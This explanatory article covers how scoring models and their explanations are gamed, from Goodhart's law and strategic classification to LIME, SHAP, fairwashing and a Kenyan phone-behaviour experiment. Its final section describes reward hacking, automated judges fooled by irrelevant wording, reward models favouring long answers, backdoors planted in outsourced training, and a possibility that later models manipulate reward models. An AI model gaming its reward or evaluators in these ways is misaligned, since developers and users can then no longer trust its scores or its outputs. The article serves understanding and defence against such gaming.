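# How AI Objectives and Explanations Are Gamed

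## Objectives, explanations and who games them

Banks, platforms, public agencies and AI developers use machine-learning models to score people, texts, products and other models. The scores determine who gets a loan, which page comes first in a search, or what kind of answer a chatbot learns to give. Many of these systems also supply an explanation of each decision. Gaming means raising a score, or making a system look better, without improving what the score or explanation is meant to reflect. Applicants can game a score once they know what goes into it, and a company can game an explanation by building or choosing one that hides what its model does. Researchers call the study of gamed scores "strategic classification", and they study gamed explanations as part of adversarial machine learning, which deals with deliberate attacks on models.

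### A loan score with a written reason

Take a lender that uses three facts from each application: yearly income in thousands of pounds, missed payments in the last two years, and applications for credit in the last six months. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.) Its model computes

score = 300 + 4 × income − 40 × missed payments − 15 × recent applications

and the lender approves anyone who reaches 375. An applicant with an income of £30,000, two missed payments and three recent applications scores 300 + 120 − 80 − 45 = 295. She receives a refusal with a written reason: missed payments.

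The applicant is the decision subject, the person the system decides about. The lender is the provider, which builds or runs the system and supplies its explanations. An auditor is anyone who tests the system on others' behalf, such as a regulator, a researcher or a contractor.

An objective function is the quantity that someone trains or uses a system to maximise. Lending has two. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights 4, −40 and −15 to maximise agreement with past repayment records. In use, the lender prefers high scores to low ones, so the score becomes the objective, and applicants have good reason to maximise it too. The lender wants its money back with interest, but nobody can measure that on the day of the application, so the score serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. The decision rule is the function that turns measured features into a decision, in this case the formula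 together with the cut-off at 375.

An explanation function takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ and returns an explanation, $e(f, x)$. The lender's version finds the feature that lowered the score most and prints its name. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) uses the same notion, and calls an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it summarises the model's behaviour across a dataset.

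Anyone can read the formula above. A deep neural network has millions of weights and no such formula, so its provider needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. Because the method is separate from the network, the explanation may have low faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what determined the decision.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy that worked well in past records can stop working once people act on it. The standard statement of this is Goodhart's law, which holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". It comes from *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the reprint of a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By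 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The best-known version is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law covers more than gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and only one of them needs an opponent:

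- Regressional: choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. Suppose the score equals true creditworthiness plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. An applicant who scores 2 then has an expected creditworthiness of only 1.
- Extremal: the lender learned its formula from ordinary applicants, and the relationship fails for extraordinary ones.
- Causal: the lender's own action cuts the link. If it deletes old missed payments from its files, scores go up and repayment stays where it was.
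- Adversarial: somebody with other goals than the lender's acts on the proxy. This is gaming.

So a gap between score and outcome does not prove that anyone cheated. The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how much damage it does depends on the shape of the error. They distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Errors with long tails, meaning that very large errors are not vanishingly rare, make the harmful case more likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming that the goal and the error are independent.

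Goodhart has since applied his law to credit. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who know the scoring formula and alter their features at a cost. The section on known scoring rules covers this approach in detail.

### Gaming and honest improvement

People who change their behaviour to suit a score may be improving or gaming it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes the two by the counterfactual effect of changing a person's features on the true outcome. She has improved if her response to the rule makes the true outcome better, and has gamed the rule if her response changes the prediction but not the outcome.

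Rayid Ghani, a data scientist whose team built risk models for schools and police departments, gives one example of gaming a score and one of improving it legitimately. One model estimated which pupils would fail to graduate on time, and school officials did not want teachers to see it. Although the model scored pupils, a teacher who expected to be judged on those scores could game them by inflating the pupils' maths grades. The risk scores would fall, but the pupils would probably still not graduate, and by then it would be too late to hold their ninth-grade teacher to account. Police departments flag officers who use force too often, and an officer who lowers their score by cutting unjustified uses of force has done what the department wanted.

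The same police system also produces a case in between. Under a rule that flags officers who use force more than three times in 90 days, an officer near the limit can behave carefully until the old incidents drop out of the window. Ghani counts this brief period of care as a benefit, but says it defeats the purpose of the warning over time.

Which response people choose depends partly on the features. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) calls a feature causal if changing it changes the true outcome, and otherwise a proxy feature. In the loan formula, income is plausibly causal, since a higher income makes repayment easier, but the number of recent applications is much less so. Our applicant could gain 45 points by waiting six months before applying again, without any change in her finances. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*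 (2026) concludes that classifiers built on spurious correlations risk being gamed, whereas a classifier built on causal features can become more accurate as people adapt to it, provided they are willing to adapt enough.

### How the standard explanations work

**LIME** fits a small, readable model to the behaviour of a large one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of $x$ as

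$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ a candidate simple model, $z$ an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ a string of ones and zeros recording which parts of $x$ the copy keeps. The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the distance $D$ grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In practice, LIME removes random words from a text or hides random patches of an image, runs $f$ on each copy, and fits a linear model with a fixed maximum number of features, giving the closest copies the most weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. LIME traced its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which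 have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

**SHAP** divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. It is a feature attribution method, as LIME is: it gives each feature a number for its share in the decision. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing from the Shapley value, a device in game theory for sharing out a joint gain:

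$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula averages feature $i$'s contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution that satisfies three conditions: the attributions sum to the prediction, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows.

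For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to weight × (value − average value). Suppose applicants earn £40,000 on average and have an average of 0.5 missed payments and one recent application. The average score is then 425.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousand) | 30 | 40 | 4 | −40 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −40 | −60 |
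| Recent applications | 3 | 1 | −15 | −30 |

The attributions sum to −130, and 425 − 130 = 295. Missed payments have the largest negative share, so the letter gives them as the reason. With 30 features, the exact calculation covers more than a billion combinations, so practical versions use a sample of them. They commonly fill in the missing features from other people's records as if features were independent, which produces some applicants who could not exist. These inputs are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything the system receives in real use, and a provider can build a biased model that behaves well on exactly those inputs.

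**Gradient saliency maps** need access to the model's internals. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the score $S_c$ for a class such as "dog" and computes its derivative with respect to each pixel of the image. These derivatives are the weights of a linear approximation to the network around that image. Each pixel's brightness on the map is the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels, and one backward pass yields the whole map. Such maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, instead weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients, which gives a coarser heatmap tied more closely to the class. For the loan formula, the gradient is (4, −40, −15) for every applicant.

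**Counterfactual explanations** state what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate them with a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. To find one, they hold the model fixed and search for a new input $x'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

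The first term pulls the prediction towards the wanted result $y'$, and the program raises $\lambda$ until the match is close enough. The second term keeps $x'$ near the real applicant. For $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results, because this tends to leave most features unchanged. Our applicant needs 80 more points, which she could get by raising her income by £20,000 to £50,000 or by having no missed payments instead of two. If the typical spread is £8,000 for income and one for missed payments, the income change has a distance of 20/8 = 2.5 and the missed-payments change has a distance of 2. The search therefore returns the missed-payments change, even though she cannot undo missed payments. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend giving people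 several different counterfactuals.

**Surrogate models** are simple models that imitate a complex one and serve as its explanation. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes running the complex model on the training data, then training a simple model, such as a decision tree, on its predictions instead of the true outcomes. A fidelity score measures how well the two models agree. R-squared is the usual choice, according to *Explainable Predictive Modeling for Limited Spectral Data* (2022), which also warns that a surrogate can be an excellent copy of a bad model because real outcomes play no part in the fitting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that most surrogates match the original only on a finite set of cases. The same survey reports one exception, a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who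 showed how to turn any random forest, which combines many decision trees, into a single tree that behaves identically.

These methods can give different explanations of the same refusal, all of them correct. SHAP ranks missed payments first, at −60, while a counterfactual may mention only income. The provider usually chooses which explanation the applicant reads.

### Who games, and with what powers

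Security researchers classify attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. Baniecki and Biecek describe this scheme for attacks on training data, but it works just as well for anyone with a reason to game a score or an explanation.

| Party | What it wants | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | A favourable decision | Its own data, the decision, the stated reason, published advice | Its own features, at some cost |
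| Provider | To look accurate and fair | Everything | The model, the explanation function, what an auditor receives |
| Outside attacker | A wrong decision or a misleading explanation | Anything from replies to queries up to the full model | Inputs; with more access, training data or the model |
| Competitor | To copy the model or take its customers | Public explanations and replies to its own test queries | Its own queries, products and content |
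| Model under training | No wants need be assumed: training favours outputs with higher reward | Its input, and whatever past rewards have shaped in it | Its outputs |

Providers talk most about gaming by the decision subject. Wachter and colleagues list the fear of gaming among the reasons companies give for keeping their algorithms secret, alongside trade secrets and other people's privacy. Competitors could use explanations to uncover those trade secrets. A rival lender, for example, could file test applications, collect the reasons for refusal and work out roughly where the cut-off lies.

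Yet the provider has far more power than any of them, and it also has a motive. Goodhart wrote in *Goodhart's law* that central banks are often tempted to make it look as if they have hit their own targets, and may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others to do so. A lender that has promised regulators a fair model is in much the same position.

Outside attackers may not be loan applicants themselves. Some want to cause a wrong prediction, while others want to change only the explanation, for instance to discredit the provider. If a company outsources the training of its model, an attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern that only the attacker knows.

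Unlike the other parties, the model under training can game its objective without intending to. Suppose the lender has a language model write its refusal letters and trains it to maximize the scores given by a second model, called a reward model. If good letters in the reward model's own training data happened to be long, the reward model may score longer letters higher, and the letters will grow without getting better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate this and treats active manipulation of the reward model as a separate matter. The paper judges the models it tested too weak for such manipulation, but expects that later models might manage it and warns that its results might then no longer hold.

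### Wrong by accident and wrong on purpose

An explanation can be unfaithful even without tampering. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same refusal can produce different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Drawing more samples does not fix every error. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where $f$ is highly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation. An explanation made of image patches also cannot show why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image.

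Poor settings do similar damage. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals on a dataset of law students, first using a plain squared distance that ignored the features' different scales. The search returned a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Dividing each feature by its spread brought the grades back into the normal range.

Manipulation means that somebody altered the input, the data, the model or the explanation function to make the explanation misleading. In the most common attack that Baniecki and Biecek describe, the attacker replaces the input $x$ with a near-identical $x'$ that leaves the prediction almost unchanged ($f(x') \approx f(x)$) but changes the explanation ($e(f, x') \neq e(f, x)$). A provider can get a similar effect by retraining the model to change its explanations while keeping its predictions the same.

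Accidental and deliberate errors in an explanation can look identical. Repeating the computation with new random samples exposes sampling noise, but a bad fit or a deliberate deception may persist across the repeats. Accidental variation can also be exploited deliberately. Without changing its model, a lender could run LIME twenty times on the same refusal and mail the applicant the most flattering result. This is fairwashing, which means making an unfair model appear fair through a chosen explanation, sample or set of answers. An auditor who sees only the letter would need the other nineteen runs to detect it.

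## Changing behaviour to suit a known scoring rule

An applicant who knows that each recent credit application lowers her score by 15 points can wait six months to get the points back. A lender that expects this can allow for it when choosing the formula. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this exchange as a game between two players, called Jury and Contestant. Its opening example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books at home should help an admissions model. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the model can buy books that nobody reads.

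### Publishing a rule and waiting for the response

Jury moves first and publishes a classifier $f$, which gives every possible set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with features $x$, sees $f$, and may switch to other features $y$ at a cost $c(x, y)$. The best response is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,\bigl[f(y) - c(x, y)\bigr].$$

Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it changes its features only if it can reach some accepted $y$ at a cost below 2. Jury wants the final decision, $f(\Delta(x))$, to match the correct label for Contestant's original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds.

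How well Jury can do depends on what it costs people to change their features. The main positive result of Hardt and colleagues concerns "separable" costs. In the simplest case, each set of features has a price, and moving from one set to another costs the difference. Suppose a book costs 0.1 and the school wants families that own more than 100. A family with 101 books will buy 19 more, at a cost of 1.9, but a family with 100 won't pay 2.0 for 20 more. The school can therefore set its bar at 120 and admit exactly the families it wanted. The general algorithm finds such a bar from labelled examples. It tries each possible bar, counts the errors that would remain once everyone within reach had moved, and keeps the bar with the fewest. With enough examples, its accuracy gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable. Hardt and colleagues also tested it on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian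 social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

For general cost functions, however, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time on large problems. This is true even if Jury knows everyone's correct label.

The school's solution also makes every family with between 101 and 119 books buy more, even though the school wanted to admit their children all along. The solution works only because books cost every family the same.

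### When costs differ between people

A loan score is a number, and people can push it up by more or less. Suppose the score is $a + bx$, where $b$ is the weight on a feature $x$. A person whose natural value is $x$ can show a different value $x'$, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. She picks $x'$ to maximise

$$a + bx' - \tfrac{c}{2}(x' - x)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $b - c(x' - x) = 0$, so she shifts the feature by $b/c$. Her score rises by $b$ times that shift, or $b^2/c$, and the effort offsets half of that gain, $b^2/2c$.

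If a feature has a weight of 2, a person with a cost of 0.5 shifts it by 4 and gains 8 points, while a person with a cost of 5 shifts it by 0.4 and gains 0.8. If the first person began 5 points behind, she finishes 8 − 5 − 0.8 = 2.2 points ahead, although neither has become more likely to repay.

If both people instead have a cost of 0.5, each gains 8 points, and the lender lowers the intercept $a$ by 8, which returns every score to where it started. Equal costs don't harm prediction, because the intercept can offset a uniform shift, but each person has still wasted effort equivalent to 4 points. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate this case in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* and find that as faking gets easier, accuracy holds steady and wasted effort grows.

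So the damage comes from some borrowers finding it easier than others to raise their scores, and even that can be harmless. If reliable borrowers find it easier, a raised score is a sign of reliability. For this reason, gaming improves the accuracy of an ordinary regression in one of the appendix's simulations, and the best response is to put more weight on the feature people can fake. A lender should worry most when the ease of raising a score depends on things unrelated to repayment, such as free time or skill with phones.

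### Fitting a rule that expects gaming

The cost model above is the one-feature version of the model that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, use to fit decision rules. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that best predict the outcome $y$ from the behaviour in the training data. The robust method replaces that behaviour with the behaviour people would show if the rule were in force:

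$$\min_{a,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y - a - b\,(x + b/c)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The weight $b$ now appears twice, once as the value of the feature and once as the incentive to fake it. If costs have no connection with $x$ or $y$, and the intercept is at its best value, the expected squared error works out as

$$\mathrm{Var}(y - bx) + b^4\,\mathrm{Var}(1/c).$$

The second term is the noise that gaming adds. If half the population has a cost $c$ of 0.5 and the other half has a cost of 5, the variance of $1/c$ is 0.81, so a weight of 2 adds 12.96 to the squared error and a weight of 1 adds 0.81. Halving the weight cuts the noise by a factor of sixteen but uses less of the feature's information. With several features, the method moves weight towards those that are harder to fake.

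Many modellers shrink their models' weights with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large ones. LASSO, a common version, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so drops weak features altogether. But it identifies weak features using data that nobody has gamed yet. Björkegren and colleagues simulated two features, the first more predictive but eight times easier to fake. As they raised the penalty, LASSO dropped the second feature and kept the first, which people were about to fake. The robust method shifted weight from the first feature to the second.

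Banning the features that are easy to fake throws away real information, and in some of the simulations it left LASSO with no features predictive enough to use.

The other usual remedy is to wait until people game the rule and then retrain it on their new behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features. The first was the most predictive and the easiest to fake. They made faking ten times easier for a random half of the population.

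| Rule | Weights on the three features | Squared error on training data | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After one retraining | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two retrainings | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Robust rule | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

People inflate the first feature, so it stops predicting the outcome and the retrained rule ignores it. They then have no reason to inflate it, so it becomes predictive again and the next retraining brings it back. After a thousand rounds, the rule was still alternating between using the feature and ignoring it. Each version performed well on the data used to fit it, so the failure is easy to miss. The robust rule performs far worse on that data, but it is the only one that works once people respond to it.

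Björkegren and colleagues chose these numbers to show a large effect. In some settings, retraining does settle on a stable rule, meaning one that fits the behaviour it causes. Researchers in *strategic classification* are still working out how hard such rules are to find, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) addresses this question. A stable rule may also be worse than the robust one, because each retraining does not account for how people would react to a different weight.

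### The phone experiment in Kenya

The robust method requires knowing how hard it is to fake behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. They modelled the experiment on digital credit, a type of small loan common in Kenya, in which an app sets the loan amount based on how the applicant uses their phone. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so their app, Smart Sensing, paid rewards instead. It ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 measures of calls, texts, app use, battery charge and movement.

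Each week, participants who opted in received a randomly assigned "challenge". In control weeks they earned a fixed sum whatever they did, which showed how they naturally behaved. Simple challenges paid for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit. The researchers also randomised the rate, and in a few cases they deducted money for the behaviour instead. Because the rates were random, any link between the rate and the behaviour had to come from the incentive.

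The costs below come from those weeks. The last column divides one cent by the cost, which gives the model's prediction for a typical participant.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (cents per action squared) | Extra per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received, 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
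| Call with someone not in the contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different person who texts the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were much easier to fake than calls, and behaviours that needed another person's cooperation tended to be harder to fake. Participants barely changed the average length of their calls, for which the estimated cost was over three million. Those who rated their own technical skills as advanced found faking 9% easier on average, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The individual figures are rough. In a simpler regression, for example, a one-cent reward produced 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. The evidence that people responded to the rewards is much stronger (p < 0.001 across the rewarded behaviours).

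In the last stage, the researchers fitted a standard LASSO rule and a robust rule for each of several traits, such as income, intelligence-test score and marital status. Each rule could use at most three behaviours. The challenge now offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led the app to classify them as, for example, high earners. For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents per call made and 0.07 per text received, and deducted 0.40 per text sent. The robust rule still weighted calls most heavily (0.54), but it cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 and replaced texts received with evening texts.

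Half of the design concerned whether participants were told the scoring rule. When the rule was hidden, they learned only the trait and the maximum reward. When it was disclosed, they also saw the formula in plain language, with sliders for calculating what they would earn. The next table gives the typical payment error across all traits in US dollars, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
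|---|---|---|
| Expected from control weeks | 3.66 (0.02) | 3.74 (0.02) |
| Hidden rule, in use | 3.78 (0.08) | 3.71 (0.07) |
| Disclosed rule, in use | 4.64 (0.17) | 4.13 (0.13) |

Compared with the hidden standard rule, the disclosed standard rule performed 23% worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the disclosed robust rule 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2 points). Björkegren and colleagues use this baseline for both because they have in mind a lender that uses a secret standard rule today and is considering disclosure. Compared with its own hidden version, the disclosed robust rule had about 11% more error. By either measure, the robust rule lost much less than the standard rule, and the difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021).

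Participants seem to have gamed the rules in the way the model assumes, though the evidence is noisier. When they could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 39% when they had to guess it. Only 17% of the estimates when the formula was visible were both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant.

How far do the results carry? Several things limit them:

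- The researchers chose traits partly because the two rules came out different for them. As the 2026 appendix acknowledges, this favours traits that are sensitive to gaming, so the average gain may be smaller elsewhere.
- Phone behaviour predicted the traits weakly to begin with. It explained about 3% of the variation in income.
- For income alone, the gap between the disclosed rules could easily be chance (p = 0.495), with only 90 and 74 weekly observations.
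- The model was too pessimistic about the standard rule. It predicted an error of $7.78 under disclosure, and the real figure was $4.64. It was close for the robust rule ($4.02 against $4.13).
- A server failure wiped out one week of data, a coding slip ruled out one trait, and another slip slightly distorted the assumed spread of gaming ability in most of the rules that participants faced.

The main figures have also changed between drafts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported losses of 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17% and 6%. The robust rule performs much better in all three versions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

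A lender might not want to run months of randomised payments to learn the costs. The researchers therefore asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, a rule for income based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the gain predicted using the measured costs, though a rule for intelligence gained nothing. Rough cost estimates may be enough to steer a rule away from the features that are easiest to fake.

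The experiment also let the researchers simulate retraining with realistic costs. Retraining took about four rounds to come close to the robust rule and then got worse again. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining.

### Who pays for the higher bar

A rule can predict well after gaming and still be unfair to the people it scores. If the lender expects gaming and raises its cut-off by 4 points, anyone who was exactly at the old cut-off has to shift the feature by 2, because its weight is 2. For the two people in the earlier example, with costs of 0.5 and 5, that shift costs 1 and 10 respectively. The second person may well give up, even though the two were equally good risks.

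When adapting to a scoring rule is harder for some groups than for others, gaps between the groups can widen even if the rule includes a fairness constraint, such as equal acceptance rates. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2019 studies that found this. It also builds on an earlier result that if the constraint is public, members of the advantaged group can plan around it, and the gap can end up wider than it would have been with no constraint. In the paper's model, keeping the constraint secret means that fewer qualified people get accepted and both groups put more effort into adapting, because nobody knows what to aim for. The paper proposes a compromise in which the decision-maker publishes a list of possible constraints without revealing which one it uses, and applicants work it out from repeated decisions. In its experiments, this narrowed the gaps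 between groups and admitted more qualified people than either full disclosure or secrecy. The approach assumes that people can make several attempts.

The burden on good applicants can also grow over time. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models a population of lenders and a population of applicants, in which strategies spread if their payoffs are above average. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant. Half the applicants can repay. The others can repay only if they make a real improvement, which costs 5, but they can fake one for 1. Lenders are either moderate or strict. Moderate lenders fall for fakes, while strict ones catch them but also refuse good applicants who do nothing extra to impress.

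From every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried, all lenders ended up strict. Bad applicants kept faking without success, and every good applicant paid to look better than they needed to. The lenders made no wrong decisions, which is a perfect result by their own measure, but the cost fell entirely on people who would have repaid anyway.

If enough applicants are good, or good loans are profitable enough, a second outcome becomes possible: lenders stay moderate, good applicants qualify without extra effort, and bad applicants get loans by faking. In one such setting, 30% of starting points led to this outcome when lenders and applicants adapted at the same speed, and 52% did when lenders adapted five times faster. Quick retraining therefore made the lenders' worst outcome more likely, which is another reason not to rely on retraining alone. The model has only two kinds of applicant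 and two kinds of lender, though, and Couto and colleagues note that faster updating was safer for both sides in a 2021 model with a single decision-maker.

### Making improvement the cheapest response

These approaches all treat a change in behaviour as hiding what a person is really like. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, Jury's accuracy depends on the features Contestant started with, so admitting a pupil who became a strong candidate by studying hard would count as a mistake. The Kenyan rules likewise aimed at traits that a week of phone use could not change. This makes sense when people change how they text or acquire books they don't read, but it would be a poor objective for a lender, which would gain from applicants who became better at repaying.

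One way to encourage real improvements is to score only features that affect the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that leads students to study and learn something of general use. In the loan formula from the previous section, the applicant's easiest way to gain 45 points is to wait six months. If the lender drops recent applications from the formula, she has to gain those points through £11,250 of extra income or a better payment record, and either would make her a safer borrower. But the lender loses whatever information recent applications gave about risk, and Björkegren and colleagues warn that restricting a rule this way can make it predict less well. The new formula may also require improvements that some applicants cannot make.

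Another way is to make faking fail. Couto and colleagues reran their model with moderate lenders that catch every fake and accept every real improvement, while strict lenders refuse bad applicants whether they fake or improve. Improving costs 4 more than faking, and a loan is worth 50, so bad applicants do better by improving than by faking once more than 4/50, or 8%, of lenders are moderate. From 96% of starting points, the model now settled with moderate lenders, bad applicants who improved, and good applicants who bore no extra cost. The threshold is low because the extra cost of improving is small compared with the value of the loan. Couto and colleagues acknowledge that perfect detection is a strong assumption.

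They also tried a version in which moderate lenders still fall for fakes but strict lenders offer recourse, which means telling refused applicants what to change, much as a counterfactual explanation does. Strict lenders accept anyone who really improves and still catch fakes. When the model started with an even mix of strategies, all the bad applicants ended up improving, but about 65% of lenders became strict and the good applicants kept paying. When it started with mostly moderate lenders and mostly honest applicants, it never settled. Once fewer than 8% of lenders were strict, faking became worthwhile again and spread. Lenders became stricter in response, and applicants went back to improving until lenders relaxed again.

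## Fooling automated judges and reward models

Language models often grade essays, chatbot answers and computer programs produced by people or other models. A model used this way is called an automated judge. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, and they also train new models on the judges' scores. If a judge mistakenly gives an answer a high score during training, the new model learns to repeat whatever earned that score, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

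### From a text to a score

A judge receives a prompt with grading instructions, the text to grade and usually the question that the text answers. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as a function

$$R = P_\theta(X, C),$$

where $X$ is the text or texts, $C$ the instructions and any worked examples, and $\theta$ the model's weights. Given one text, the judge returns a grade or a verdict. Given two, it returns a preference, and given more, a ranking.

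A yes/no verdict comes down to comparing two numbers. A language model assigns a number to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, with higher numbers for likelier tokens. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, subtract the number for "Yes" from the number for "No":

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}.$$

The judge rejects the answer if $F$ is positive and approves it if $F$ is negative, so any wording that pushes $F$ below zero gets the answer approved, even if that wording has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

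A reward model usually returns a single number, or score, for an answer. Developers train it on human comparisons so that the answers people preferred get higher scores. It is a learned proxy for human preferences, with errors that come from limited data and from the biases of the people who made the comparisons.

Automated judges look reliable on ordinary answers, which nobody has picked for their effect on the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for such answers in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, against 65.7% for an individual human. GPT-4 preferred the longer of two answers slightly more often than people did (68% against 64%).

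### Why picking the top score also picks errors

Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Let a judge's score, like the loan score in that example, be true quality plus error:

$$S = Q + E,$$

where $Q$ and $E$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best of 100 answers by judged score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. As with the loan score, half of that is error. Someone who could see the true quality would have found an answer worth 2.5, but the judge's favourite is worth only about 1.8.

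Selection still helps here. With 10,000 answers, the winner scores about 5.4 and is worth 2.7, while an average answer is worth 0. As the search grows, the winner's quality rises along with the error in its score.

A rare, large error changes this. Suppose one answer in 100, regardless of quality, contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score. A batch of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such answer, and one of them will almost certainly win. The winner's average quality falls from 1.8 to about 0.8, even though the judge is as accurate as before on the other 99% of answers.

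*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of choosing answers with ever higher scores depends on how the errors in those scores are distributed. Quality keeps rising if the errors have light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and more so than quality, the benefit eventually disappears and the top-scoring answers are no better than average.

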